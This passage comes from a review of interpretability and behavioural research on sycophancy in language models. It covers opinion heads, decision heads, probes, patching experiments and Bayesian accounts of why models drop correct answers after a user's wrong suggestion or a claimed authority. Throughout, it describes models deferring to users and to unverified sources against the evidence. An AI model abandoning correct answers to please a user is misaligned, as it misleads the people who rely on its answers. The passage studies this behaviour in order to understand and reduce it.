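Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, which could affect the result because an opinion there can change how the model processes every word of the question. If the opinion came at the end, the model would process the question and the options exactly as it would without one, because later tokens cannot affect the activations at earlier tokens.

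Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, used this second order, giving three models medical licensing questions and then a hint, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong. They used the logit lens to find the layer from which the hinted answer's probability stayed at least 0.05 above the correct answer's. This was layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B.

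In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 is also where Chen and colleagues found that answers first become readable. The hinted answer was ahead as soon as answers could be read, so even with the question first, the lens provides little evidence that this model had settled on the correct answer before then.

The evidence for the order claim is better in Gemma-2-9B. Joswin and colleagues trained probes to identify the correct letter from the residual stream in runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with a hint. On questions where the physician's hint changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after layer 28. Taken at face value, this means the stream still carried the letter the model would have given without the hint until shortly before the model gave the other one.

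Joswin and colleagues go further and conclude that the hint erases the correct answer, which would contradict the output-only claim that deference leaves the answer intact, but the probes can't establish erasure. When the model answers correctly without a hint, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to state, so a probe can succeed by detecting the letter the model is about to state. If the hint changes that letter, such a probe will pick the hinted letter and score below the 25% expected from guessing, even if a trace of the correct answer remains elsewhere.

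They argue that the correct answer cannot merely have moved, because a more flexible, non-linear probe also fails to find it. However, that probe was trained only on runs without a hint, so neither probe was trained to detect a correct answer that moved to a new direction under pressure. Training new probes on the hinted runs would be a fairer test.

They also computed the difference between the activations with and without the hint for each question, and added it to the run without the hint at the crossover layer. This is the same as activation patching, since the sum is the activation with the hint. It reproduced 63% to 82% of the reversals, so by that layer the position where the model answers already held most of what was needed for the reversal. Adding the average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7%.

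The failure of the average is weak evidence by itself, because a run without a hint contains no suggestion to defer to. Joswin and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They took runs in which a medical student or a resident gave the hint and added the average difference between a physician's hint and a first-year student's. Adding this average barely changed accuracy, while adding the differences for individual questions made the models much less accurate. A signal to defer that didn't depend on the question should have survived the averaging, so either the models had no such signal or they had already turned it into a particular answer letter by the layer tested.

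### The signal that shrinks in a larger model

At each layer, Pandey averages a log-odds score over the trials in which the model resisted a wrong opinion and subtracts the average over the trials in which it gave in. Pandey reports that this difference peaks in the middle layers of two models but not in those of a much larger one, and interprets the peaks as the model first moving towards the correct answer and then overriding it. Because Pandey's prompts end with "Am I correct?", the lens measures whether the model agrees with the user rather than its answer to the question. The table compares the largest value of the difference with its value at the last layer.

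| | Layers | Largest difference | Where it occurs | Difference at last layer | Excess of largest over last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.12 | Layer 19 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.60 | Layer 30 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.86 | Layer 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

The excess measures only how far apart two groups of trials are, whereas the order claim is about the lead of the correct answer in trials where the model gives way. What the excess means also depends on how Pandey calculated the log-odds. The paper defines them as the odds between "the model's answer-token and its opposite", which can be read in two ways.

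Suppose the score is the log-odds of "no" over "yes" in every trial. If the model detects the error and then overrides that detection, both groups should favour "no" in the middle layers, with scores of, say, 4 each. At the end, the resisting group would still score 4 and the other would have fallen to −3, so the difference between them would grow from 0 to 7 without peaking in the middle. On this reading, a peak means that the two groups differed most in the middle layers, so the model was already leaning towards different replies. Llama-3.1-70B comes closest to the pattern predicted by detection followed by override.

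If the score is instead the log-odds of whichever word the model ends up choosing, the signs reverse for the trials in which it gives way, and the same history produces a difference of 8 in the middle layers and 1 at the end. This is the peak that Pandey describes. But a peak would also appear if the model were more confident in the middle layers of the trials in which it resisted. Plotting the trials in which it gave way separately would distinguish these explanations, whichever way the score is defined.

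The trend with size is also uncertain. Pandey suggests that the distinct override in small models is replaced by a more distributed process at 70 billion parameters. But Pandey tested one model at each size, each from a different family, so the difference could instead reflect how Google, Mistral and Meta build and train their models. Llama-3.1-8B, about the size of Mistral-7B, showed no early lead for the correct answer in the experiments by Wang and colleagues or Chen and colleagues.

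### Answers the lens cannot read

Failing to find an early lead is strong evidence against the order claim only if the lens would have detected one. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may rely on information that never appears among the top-ranked tokens.

Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has two dimensions and the output matrix reads only the first, with positive values favouring C and negative values favouring B. At layer 12 the stream is (0, 3), where the 3 encodes that C is correct, but the lens gives B and C equal scores because the first value is 0. At layer 17 a component copies the second value into the first, the stream becomes (3, 3), and C suddenly leads. The answer was present for five layers before the lens could show it. If deference stopped the copying step, the lens would never show C ahead, even though the model had found the answer.

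The tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a translation for each layer that matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of sycophancy in written reasoning, uses it because features in intermediate layers often lie in different directions from those in the last layer. Halawi and colleagues note that later researchers also found overthinking with the tuned lens, so the effect does not depend on the simpler method. But the tuned lens still translates into predicted words, so it could miss an answer that the model stores but does not state.

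The persona experiments in *Gotta Catch them all* show that the logit lens can miss information already present in a model's activations. Gemma-2-9B processed 948 social situations while playing a character who wanted harmony, sought approval or feared conflict. The characters were easiest to tell apart in the activations at layer 18, but the lens gave nearly the same next-word predictions for all of them until about layer 23.

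The paper describes three successive stages. The model represents the character most distinctly at layer 18, this representation has its largest causal effect at layer 22 or 26, and the model commits to an output at layers 32 and 33. The evidence for the last two stages is weak. Removing the directions for a character had little effect, even at layers 22 and 26. The lens predictions for a character differed most from those for a neutral character at layers 32 and 33, but the two had almost converged again by layer 40. The next word therefore hardly depended on the character, so the difference at layers 32 and 33 can't mark a commitment to different words at that position.

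These stages also concern a character assigned to the model by the system prompt, mostly in situations with no correct answer. They show that a model can hold information several layers before the lens reveals it, but not that the model finds a correct answer and then suppresses it.

Chen and colleagues found a similar delay in sycophantic reversals. When they swapped activations layer by layer, those at the answer position began to influence the reversal at about layer 12, several layers before the logit lens showed any preference. The lens had failed to detect the user's opinion in those layers. A correct answer could also be present in a form the lens can't detect, but the lens curves provide no evidence of one.

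## How a user's opinion redirects the search for an answer

Under the two-pathway hypothesis, a model first searches for an answer and then decides whether to defer to the user. Chen and colleagues propose that the user's opinion acts earlier, during the search itself. In their account, the opinion reaches the position where the model is about to answer several layers before any answer does, and it then steers the search towards the option the user named. The model would therefore never retrieve the correct answer, and no later step would have to suppress it.

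### Separating the opinion from the answer

Chen and colleagues tested this with four-option science questions from MMLU, giving the model each question in three forms. In their example, the correct answer is (D), helium.

- The plain prompt contains only the question and its options, and the model answers D.
- The opinion prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen, and the model answers B.
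- The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but exchanges two of the letters, so that helium becomes (B). The model answers B again, this time correctly.

Both altered prompts change the model's answer from D to B, but only the one with the user's opinion makes it answer incorrectly. A component that matters to both changes probably helps to find and state an option, whatever the reason for choosing it, while one that matters only when the user has stated an opinion probably handles the opinion.

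Every prompt ended with the beginning of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token had to be a letter. Llama-3.1-8B switched to at least one of the three wrong options when the user favored it on 32.8% of the questions it could reliably answer. Chen and colleagues studied only those questions, using the wrong option that shifted the model most on each. Their results therefore describe what happens when the model switches, but not what determines whether it will.

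They then patched the residual stream at the final token from the plain run into each of the other runs, layer by layer, and scored the recovery of the original answer:

recovery(ℓ) = (Δ(patched at layer ℓ) − Δ(altered run)) / (Δ(plain run) − Δ(altered run))

Δ is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one. Suppose the original letter is D and the new one is B, and Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the opinion run. If patching at some layer brings Δ to 1, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5.

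Patching a very early layer has no effect, even if the opinion affects the answer, because later layers can copy the opinion to the final position again. Recovery rises at the layers where that copying happens. In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, and no individual question reached 0.5 before then. In the opinion run, it began to rise at about layer 12. Chen and colleagues call the earlier rise "opinion registration" and the later jump "answer retrieval". Between the two, the final position already contains something that will make the model answer B, but not yet the letter of an answer the model has worked out itself.

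This is strong evidence about when the letter reaches the final position, but weaker evidence about when the model finds the answer. Helium is correct in both the plain and the label-swapped prompts. If the final position already represented "helium" at layer 13, patching would replace one representation of helium with another, and recovery would stay at zero. The model could therefore have found the answer before layer 17 without having matched it to a letter. Patching between two questions with the same options but different correct answers, such as the lightest and the second-lightest element, would show whether it had.

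### Heads that carry the opinion and heads that fetch the answer

Chen and colleagues next patched one attention head at a time. From layer 17 onwards, a head's effect in the opinion run closely matched its effect in the label-swapped run (correlation 0.85). These answer retrieval heads seem to retrieve whichever option the model is going to state. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, because a few heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a large effect in the opinion run and almost none in the label-swapped run.

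Linear probes on the output of the opinion heads could identify the option the user had named but did poorly at identifying the correct one. Probes on the output of the retrieval heads could identify the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run.

Changing the output of a few heads undid most of the reversals in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the output of the four strongest opinion heads with their output from the plain run cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy on the opinion prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6. Zeroing a small group of them removed most of the sycophantic answers and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts only slightly.

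The choice of questions makes the ablation result look somewhat stronger than it is. The questions were chosen so that Llama-3.1-8B got every plain prompt right and every opinion prompt wrong, so any disturbance could only lower accuracy on the plain prompts and raise it on the opinion prompts. In a similar experiment on three models, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that patching the eight most influential heads undid 69% to 92% of the reversals that misleading cues had caused, while patching random sets of eight heads as a control undid at most 8%. General disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain much of the effect.

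Chen and colleagues also tested whether an opinion head passes on the user's answer itself ("hydrogen") or only a reference to it ("the answer the user named"). They took a head's output from one trivia question, where the user had suggested a wrong answer, and inserted it into an unrelated question. Output from a retrieval head made the model noticeably more likely to give the wrong answer from the first question. Output from an opinion head had about a fifth of that effect, as we would expect if it carried a reference that means little in another conversation. But opinion heads may also have less influence on the model's answer in general, since they act earlier. Dividing each head's effect on the unrelated question by its effect on the first question would make the comparison fairer.

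The same two groups of heads appeared in two other models, with the opinion spread over more heads.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 32 | 42 |
| Layer where answer retrieval begins | 17 | 18 | 28 |
| Largest gain on opinion prompts from zeroing one head | 44 points | 16 points | 18 points |
| Largest loss on plain prompts from zeroing one head | 6 points | 5 points | 5 points |
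| Sycophantic answers left after patching opinion heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads) |

In Mistral and Gemma, the largest improvement from zeroing a single head was only about three times the largest harm, compared with seven times in Llama. Handling an opinion and answering a question are less cleanly separated in Mistral and Gemma.

### Other ways of stating an opinion

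A head that merely copied the letter B would pass all these tests, so Chen and colleagues measured the effects of the early heads in three other settings and correlated them with the original effects. The correlation was 0.85 when the model answered open trivia questions, which have no letters, and 0.73 when the user named the wrong option in a second turn, after the model had answered correctly. It was 0.86 when the user's letter was replaced with a description that shared no words with the option, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. In each setting, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before. Mistral and Gemma also each used largely the same early heads for all these forms of opinion.

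The description test is the most convincing, because copying letters or words could not produce its result. The result for open questions needs more caution, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects. If every head's effect were a tenth of its usual size on open questions, the correlation would still be 1.

Gupta and colleagues found much smaller effects on open questions. In Gemma-2-2B, patching seven heads undid 80% of the reversals that a user's suggestion caused on multiple-choice questions, but patching the heads of this circuit undid only 16% on open trivia questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching undid 4 of 56 reversals on open questions, one more than the best random set of heads. Their circuit includes later heads that help to select an option, so both findings could be correct. The same early heads may carry the opinion in both formats while different later heads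 turn it into an answer. If so, the evidence for opinion heads applies to open questions too, but the explanation of how later heads use the opinion so far covers only multiple choice.

### How a persuasive passage changes the choice

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced the later part of the process in more detail in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. In their prompts, the user argues for a wrong answer rather than just stating it as an opinion. The argument is a passage between the question and the options that uses logic, an appeal to authority or an appeal to emotion. Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, answered 62% of the questions correctly without a passage. When a passage was added, it got 47% of those cases wrong.

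Sun and colleagues patched every head in the model and found that head 24 in layer 17 mattered far more than the rest. Restoring its output from the run without a passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average. They call such heads decision heads. Chen and colleagues saw answer retrieval begin in the same layer, and Gupta and colleagues independently found that the head with the same number was the most important one for misleading cues in Llama-3.1-8B.

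A decision head copies from earlier tokens rather than weighing up the options. Like any attention head, it compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier token, and copies mostly from the tokens that match best. When Sun and colleagues restored only the weights this head gives to each token, leaving the copied content unchanged, they recovered 42 of the 47 points. So the passage works mainly by shifting the head's attention to another option, which the head then copies.

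They next looked for a simple rule behind that turn. A good approximation to the match between the final position and token *j* is

match(*j*) ≈ *a* × *c* × (*u* · *h*ⱼ)

where *h*ⱼ holds the activations at token *j*, *u* is a fixed direction, *c* is a constant of the head and *a* is a positive number that depends only on the final position. Since *a* and *c* are the same for every option, the ranking depends entirely on *u* · *h*ⱼ, which Sun and colleagues call the option-routing feature. For example, the feature might be 1.2 on the correct option and 0.4 on a wrong one. If a passage raises the wrong option's value to 1.5, the head turns to it and copies it.

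To test whether the feature affects the model's choice, the researchers removed it from all the keys and then added it back to one option at eight times its usual standard deviation. Each option took its turn as the chosen one, so a model unaffected by the change would select it 25% of the time. Llama-3-8B selected it 56% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 88%. The feature clearly influences the choice, but even with this very large change, Llama selected another option in nearly half of the trials.

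To test the final link, from the passage to the feature, Sun and colleagues replaced the wrong answer's name in the passage with a vague phrase, such as "a person" for "Christopher Columbus", and left the options unchanged. They then swapped the outputs of eight earlier heads at the option tokens between the two versions. In Llama, inserting outputs from the vague version into the persuasive run closed 46% of the gap in the correct answer's probability, and the reverse swap closed 72%. In Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 63% and 12%. Holding the decision heads' attention fixed suppressed the changes that patching earlier layers otherwise caused, so the effect runs largely through the decision heads.

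Sun and colleagues slightly oversimplify when they describe the earlier heads as reading persuasive keywords. From the text of the wrong option, the selected heads gave about 40% of their attention to the passage. Of that share, 29% fell on the name and more than half on other ordinary words. Passages also kept much of their effect when they described the wrong answer without naming it. In Llama, the error rate fell only from 47% to 34%, and the same decision head remained the most important.

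In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the user's opinion changes the representation at the final position, which supplies the query, while in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the passage changes the representations of the option tokens, which supply the keys that the query is matched against. The order of the prompt may explain this difference. Sun and colleagues' passage comes before the options, so it can affect how the model processes them. An opinion in a second turn comes after the options and can only act through later tokens.

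### The tetrahedron of options

When Sun and colleagues plotted the output of the decision head, the points formed four clusters, one for each answer option, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Three dimensions captured 85% of the variation, and the fourth added only 2%. Restoring just the part of the output in those three dimensions recovered as much of the correct answer's probability as restoring the whole output, while restoring just the remaining part had almost no effect.

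Any four points that are equally far apart form a tetrahedron, so a head that represents four options equally distinctly will produce one. The movement of the head's output is more informative than the shape. The output jumped from the corner for the correct answer to the corner for the wrong one when a passage succeeded in misleading the model, and stayed where it was when the passage failed. It did not drift into the space between the corners, as it would if the head passed on a mixture of both answers for a later component to select from.

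This counts against a simple version of the two-pathway hypothesis, in which the model retrieves the correct answer through its usual route and a later step replaces it. The most important head's output already represents the wrong option. But the jump may look sharper than it usually is, because Sun and colleagues seem to have left out cases where the model's chosen option led by less than 10 percentage points. The clusters also describe only one head, so another could still carry the correct answer.

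Sun and colleagues looked for a remaining difference between the correct option and the wrong one that the model had chosen. Probes on the tokens of the two options told them apart with 81% to 90% accuracy on new questions, where guessing would give 50%. This does not establish that the model still marks the correct option as correct, because the passage argues for only one of the two options and the probes could have detected which one it supports. Testing whether a probe can tell the correct option from the two other wrong options, which the passage does not support either, would avoid this problem.

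### When the user names no answer

When a user expresses doubt without naming another answer, the opinion heads have no option to refer to. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of pushback by letting the model answer correctly, having the user express doubt, and asking for the answer letter again. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it could reliably answer, Mistral-7B on 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B on 0.8%. Gemma changed its answer in only 12 cases, too few to analyse.

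When the user only expressed doubt, the early heads involved were largely different from those involved when the user named an option in the second turn. In Llama, the heads' effects in the two cases had a correlation of only 0.27, and the two sets of ten strongest heads had four in common. Some heads helped to preserve the correct answer when the user named an alternative, but helped to weaken it when the user only expressed doubt. After the user expressed doubt, probes could identify the original correct answer from the output of several of these heads. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer so that another can take its place.

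This comes closer to the two-pathway picture than anything they found for stated opinions, because the correct answer is present while components push the model away from it. But here too the heads may just be copying the answer the model has already written. Their position in the network makes this likely, since they carry the answer's letter in layers before 17, and in a first turn the letter does not reach the final position until layer 17. The quickest source for the letter is the "(D)" already in the transcript.

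The heads may be tracking the model's previous answer rather than the correct one. Chen and colleagues kept only conversations in which the first answer was right, so the two were always the same. If the experimenters wrote a wrong first answer on the model's behalf and the heads then encoded it, that would show that they respond to what the model has said rather than to what is true. The heads that Genadi and colleagues linked to reversals attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's apology, so heads that copy the first answer could be only part of the process.

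The evidence for suppression is also indirect. The probes show that a head's output contains the original answer, and the patching shows that this output makes the model less likely to give that answer. Neither measures whether the head itself lowers the logit of the answer's letter. A general tendency not to repeat an answer when asked again could produce the same results, and a neutral request such as "Please answer again" would test for it.

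Such a tendency could be useful when the first answer was wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect of pushback on four-option questions depended on how much the model could write before choosing. In three tests on Qwen models, pushback lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points when replies were limited to 96 tokens, but raised it by 3.8 to 5.7 points when the limit was 1,024. Chen and colleagues required the model to answer immediately with a letter, so the attention heads they identified may show how a model abandons an answer when it has no chance to reconsider it.

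The routes used by the two kinds of pressure, doubt and stated opinion, partly overlap. Gupta and colleagues studied conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer, and patched heads chosen for their role in stated opinions and other cues. Patching reversed 75% of the answer changes in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 3% for random heads. In Llama, the whole effect came from heads that help to write the answer. Doubt and opinion may therefore enter through different early heads and act through some of the same later ones. However, a scripted reply after the challenge named another option in about 40% of cases, so the conversations did not always test doubt alone.

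### Whether redirected retrieval is still two pathways

For stated opinions, the experiments support two separable sets of components. Opinion heads bring in the user's suggestion and retrieval heads fetch an option. Removing the opinion heads leaves most of the model's plain accuracy intact. But the two pathways meet before the model has chosen an answer, and the retrieval heads return only one option. The model therefore runs a single search with the opinion as an extra input, so the independence claim can be true while the order and output-only claims are false.

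A defender of the two-pathway hypothesis has a good reply, based on where the model finds the answer. In Sun and colleagues' prompts without a passage, the decision head attended to the correct option because the routing feature was generally highest there. That option's tokens therefore carried a signal favouring it before layer 17. A user's opinion that comes after the options cannot alter that signal. The model would have assessed the options before it processed the opinion, and what Chen and colleagues call retrieval would be closer to deciding what to say than to finding out what is true.

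This reply also limits the erasure that Joswin and colleagues infer, because their hint came after the options and did not change what the model had already computed there. The reply does not hold for Sun and colleagues' own persuasive prompts, where the passage came before the options and changed the mark. Whether it holds when the user gives an opinion in a second turn remains open. Measuring the routing feature on the options in the first turn, for questions where the model later yields to the user's opinion, would show whether the mark reliably picks out the correct answer.

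Even if it does, the route that overrides the mark is not specific to deference. Gupta and colleagues found that largely the same heads respond to a user's opinion, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with a wrong label. Sun and colleagues found that the decision heads they identified also matter when the model is right to change its answer. They gave models an ambiguous story, for which the right response was that nobody could tell, and then a fuller version that settled the question. When they copied the output of head 24 in layer 17 from the fuller version into the ambiguous one, Llama gave the fuller version's answer in 45% of cases, more than with any other head. The model seems to use one mechanism to let different kinds of context, including a mistaken user's opinion, change its choice.

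Gemma-2-2B chose the option a user named on 71% of questions even when the user began, "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", compared with 14% without the suggestion. Reducing the model's attention to an ordinary opinion to a tenth of its usual strength removed about three-quarters of the wrong answers the opinion had added, but also about three-quarters of the accuracy that a correct opinion had added. Reducing this attention therefore makes the model less open to suggestions in general, whether they are right or wrong.

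None of these experiments establishes why models adopt some wrong suggestions and resist others. Llama-3.1-8B resisted all three wrong options on about two-thirds of the questions it could reliably answer. If the user's opinion simply competes with the model's support for the correct answer, strengthening that support should prevent reversals. Gupta and colleagues tried to do this by steering models to be more confident before any cue appeared. Across 13 settings in four model families, higher confidence went with fewer reversals in seven and more in six, which is some evidence against simple competition. But the steering direction barely predicted which answers would flip (an AUROC of 0.53), while the models' measured confidence predicted it better (0.69). The steering may have raised the probability of the answer without strengthening whatever makes a model keep it.

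## Sycophancy as giving the user's word too much weight as evidence

A model could abandon a correct answer without deciding to defer to the user. It might treat the user's suggestion as evidence, combine it with what it already has, and state whichever answer the combined evidence favors. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy on factual questions works roughly like this, and they call the general process in-context updating. A model needs this process to accept corrections, so they count an update as sycophantic only when the model gives an unsupported remark from the user too much weight.

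### How a reasonable answer can flip

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a user's suggestion should move a model's answer. For example, on a question with four options, a model might give the right option, R, a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one, W, a probability of 0.1. The user picks the right option 70% of the time and each of the three wrong options 10% of the time. The user now suggests W.

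P(R | user names W) / P(W | user names W) = [P(user names W | R) / P(user names W | W)] × [P(R) / P(W)]

The user names W 10% of the time if R is correct and 70% of the time if W is correct, so the suggestion divides the odds of R over W by 7. Odds of 8 to 1 become 8 to 7, and the model keeps its answer. But suppose the model had started with probabilities of 0.6 for R and 0.2 for W. The odds of 3 to 1 become 3 to 7, and the model switches to the wrong answer.

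An experimenter who asked the plain question would probably see no difference between the two cases, because a model that always states its most probable answer would give R in both. The usual filter would then count the second case as one in which the model knew the answer and gave it up. A model can therefore appear to defer to the user just because its knowledge is weak, even when it has weighed the suggestion correctly.

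After the switch, R still has a probability of about 27%, assuming the other two options share the remaining 0.2. A probe might therefore find a trace of the correct answer even though the model isn't withholding it, but stating the answer to which it now gives the highest probability.

A user's answer multiplies the odds on the option they name by 3*p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the user is right. This factor is 1 for a user who guesses (*p* = 25%), 3 for one who is right half the time, and 27 for one who is right 90% of the time. A model that favours R by 8 to 1 should keep R if the user is right less than about 73% of the time. If it treats a user who is right half the time as if they were right 90% of the time, it switches when it should not. Shapira and colleagues call this excess weight sycophancy.

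The same reasoning applies when a user expresses doubt without proposing another answer. Suppose that users question 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. "Are you sure?" then divides the odds of the model's answer against each alternative by 3, so odds of 8 to 1 become 8 to 3, and odds of 3 to 1 become even.

Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, so this is a version of the one-score model described earlier, in which pressure subtracts a fixed amount from the support for the correct answer. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule to judge whether an update is warranted. They do not claim that language models carry out this calculation, and they note that models often depart from the rule.

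### Uncertain answers are easier to overturn

If a user's suggestion competes with the model's own support for an answer, it should change uncertain answers more often than confident ones. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* tested this on seven models by asking them each ten-option question up to 100 times and recording how much their answers varied. Each model then chose among four of the ten options, and a user proposed a fifth, which was always wrong. On economics questions, the models switched to the user's option 10% of the time on average when all their sampled answers had agreed, and 38% of the time when they had not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5% and 22%. On medical diagnosis, the averages were closer, at 29% and 40%.

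The paper calls the switches from unanimous answers "pure sycophancy". Unanimity does not prove certainty, since a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.99 would still produce 100 identical samples more than a third of the time. But by the formula above, a user would have to be right about 97% of the time for their word to outweigh odds of 99 to 1. Slight hidden uncertainty therefore does little to justify the switches of a model such as Gemma-3-27B, which abandoned 40% of its unanimous diagnoses.

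In some of the switches, the model may have settled for a wrong answer from the first four options and then preferred the fifth on its merits. Offering the fifth option neutrally would show how many switches the user caused.

Pokharel and Agrawal call giving up a correct answer "true sycophancy" and giving up a wrong one "uninformed deference". On TruthfulQA, averaged over six languages, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 65% of trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 50%, but each gave up a correct answer in about 23% of trials. Most of the gap came from trials where the model's first answer was wrong, which were more common for Llama.

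When the models changed a wrong answer, they switched to the right one between 40% and 45% of the time, which is close to what random switching would produce. The MMLU questions had four options, so a random switch from a wrong answer would be right a third of the time. If the TruthfulQA questions all had three options, like the example in the paper, a random switch would be right half the time on those, making the average about 42%. The models seem to have had little information about which of the remaining options was correct.

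This division still does not separate reasonable updates from excessive ones, because it depends on whether the first answer was correct, not on how well the model supported it. In the Bayes example, the switch from 0.6 counts as true sycophancy. The updating account can explain why Qwen abandoned far more of its correct answers in English than in Japanese only if the model gave the same pushback much more weight in English, or held its English answers less firmly despite getting more of them right.

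### The extra weight of the user's own opinion

An account that lets the weight of the user's word vary freely can fit any pattern of reversals. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to measure that weight by comparing three prompts. The first gave the model a situation and some relevant evidence and asked how probable an outcome was. The second added that a named third party believed the outcome would occur. The third replaced that person's name with "I". Any rational response to hearing an opinion should already appear when the opinion is the third party's, so they treat the further shift caused by "I" as sycophancy.

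The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether a culture would accept them. The table shows the shift in the log-odds of the outcome when the models stated their probabilities directly.

| | Shift from a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
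| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 1.16 would raise a probability of 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.08 would raise it only to 52%. The two small Llama models responded to the user and hardly at all to anyone else, which looks much more like deference than weighing testimony. GPT-4o-mini responded to an opinion largely regardless of who held it. The further shift was statistically significant in all six models, so the user had some additional effect even where the shift was small.

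Whether that effect is irrational is harder to say. A user who brings a problem to a model may know more about it than a stranger with a first name, so some extra weight could be reasonable. Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each stated probability lay from a Bayesian one, which they calculated from the model's own estimates:

P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

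Here X is the outcome and E is the evidence in the prompt. The user's opinion does not appear in the formula, so the benchmark gives it no weight and can count even a justified response to it as an error.

They report that the user's opinion increased this error when a model had overestimated the outcome, and usually reduced it when the model had underestimated it. Most of this follows from arithmetic, because they selected cases in which the stated probability was above the Bayesian one and the opinion raised it further, which always increases the error. Across all cases, the opinion increased the error in some models and reduced it in others.

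In a more informative experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own most consistent probability estimates, using the same target whether the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. The extra shift from attributing the opinion to the user ("I") fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift caused by a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. Training removed most of the user's special influence but left the model open to opinions in general, so these two effects can change separately in this small model.

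### Credible sources outweigh users in frontier models

Shapira and colleagues ran their behavioural tests on two frontier models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly on its own. They added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that Llama-3.3-70B ranked most plausible, and varied only the source of the endorsement. The source could be the user ("I believe the answer is B"), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool.

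The models followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's. They also followed an anonymous source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. A reflex of agreeing with the user would not make models follow a source more often when it is more credible.

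*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) found a similar ordering on trivia questions, even though the user claimed to be a domain expert. A note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models. In most of them, the note had more effect than the user's endorsement of the same answer. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to neither.

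It is rational to follow a source more often as its accuracy rises, but a model may still adjust by the wrong amount. On a ten-option question, a source that is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly multiplies the odds on the option it names by 9. But Shapira and colleagues chose the most tempting wrong option, which a mistaken source is most likely to name. If half of the source's errors fell on that option, naming it would only double its odds. A model that assumed evenly spread errors would give the source too much weight while appearing to respond sensibly to its accuracy.

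The comparison also doesn't separate the user from the source as fully as it appears to. In most conditions, the sentence about the professor or the textbook is part of the user's message, so the model has only the user's word that the source made the claim. The exception is the lookup tool, which the model calls itself. Its false result was among the most persuasive, but most models shifted nearly as much when the user reported what the tool had returned. The models seem to respond to the kind of support described, largely regardless of whether anyone has verified it.

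A low rate of sycophancy can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, they adopted it in 27% and 98% of cases. These figures are not flip rates, because half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and on these the user or source suggested the correct answer. Opus 5 was much less likely to adopt suggestions overall, but only slightly more likely to adopt them from a credible source than from an unsupported user. A model that weighed evidence well would resist the user's unsupported suggestions and still accept the credible source's corrections.

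The difference could come from confidence, since a more confident model will resist answers from anyone. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with and without measures meant to reduce sycophancy. Two system prompts warned against agreeing too readily with the user and mentioned no other source. Adoption of the source's answers fell along with adoption of the user's, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models). This is good evidence that the two tendencies are linked, though part of the link may come from the prompt format, because an instruction to question the user's claims could also apply to the user's claim about a professor.

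### When the user cannot see the answer

If a model finds the correct answer and then separately decides whether to state it, it should withhold the answer less often when the user won't see the reply. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the reply and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. They also told the models each time that only factual correctness would affect the score. The user's wrong suggestion shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

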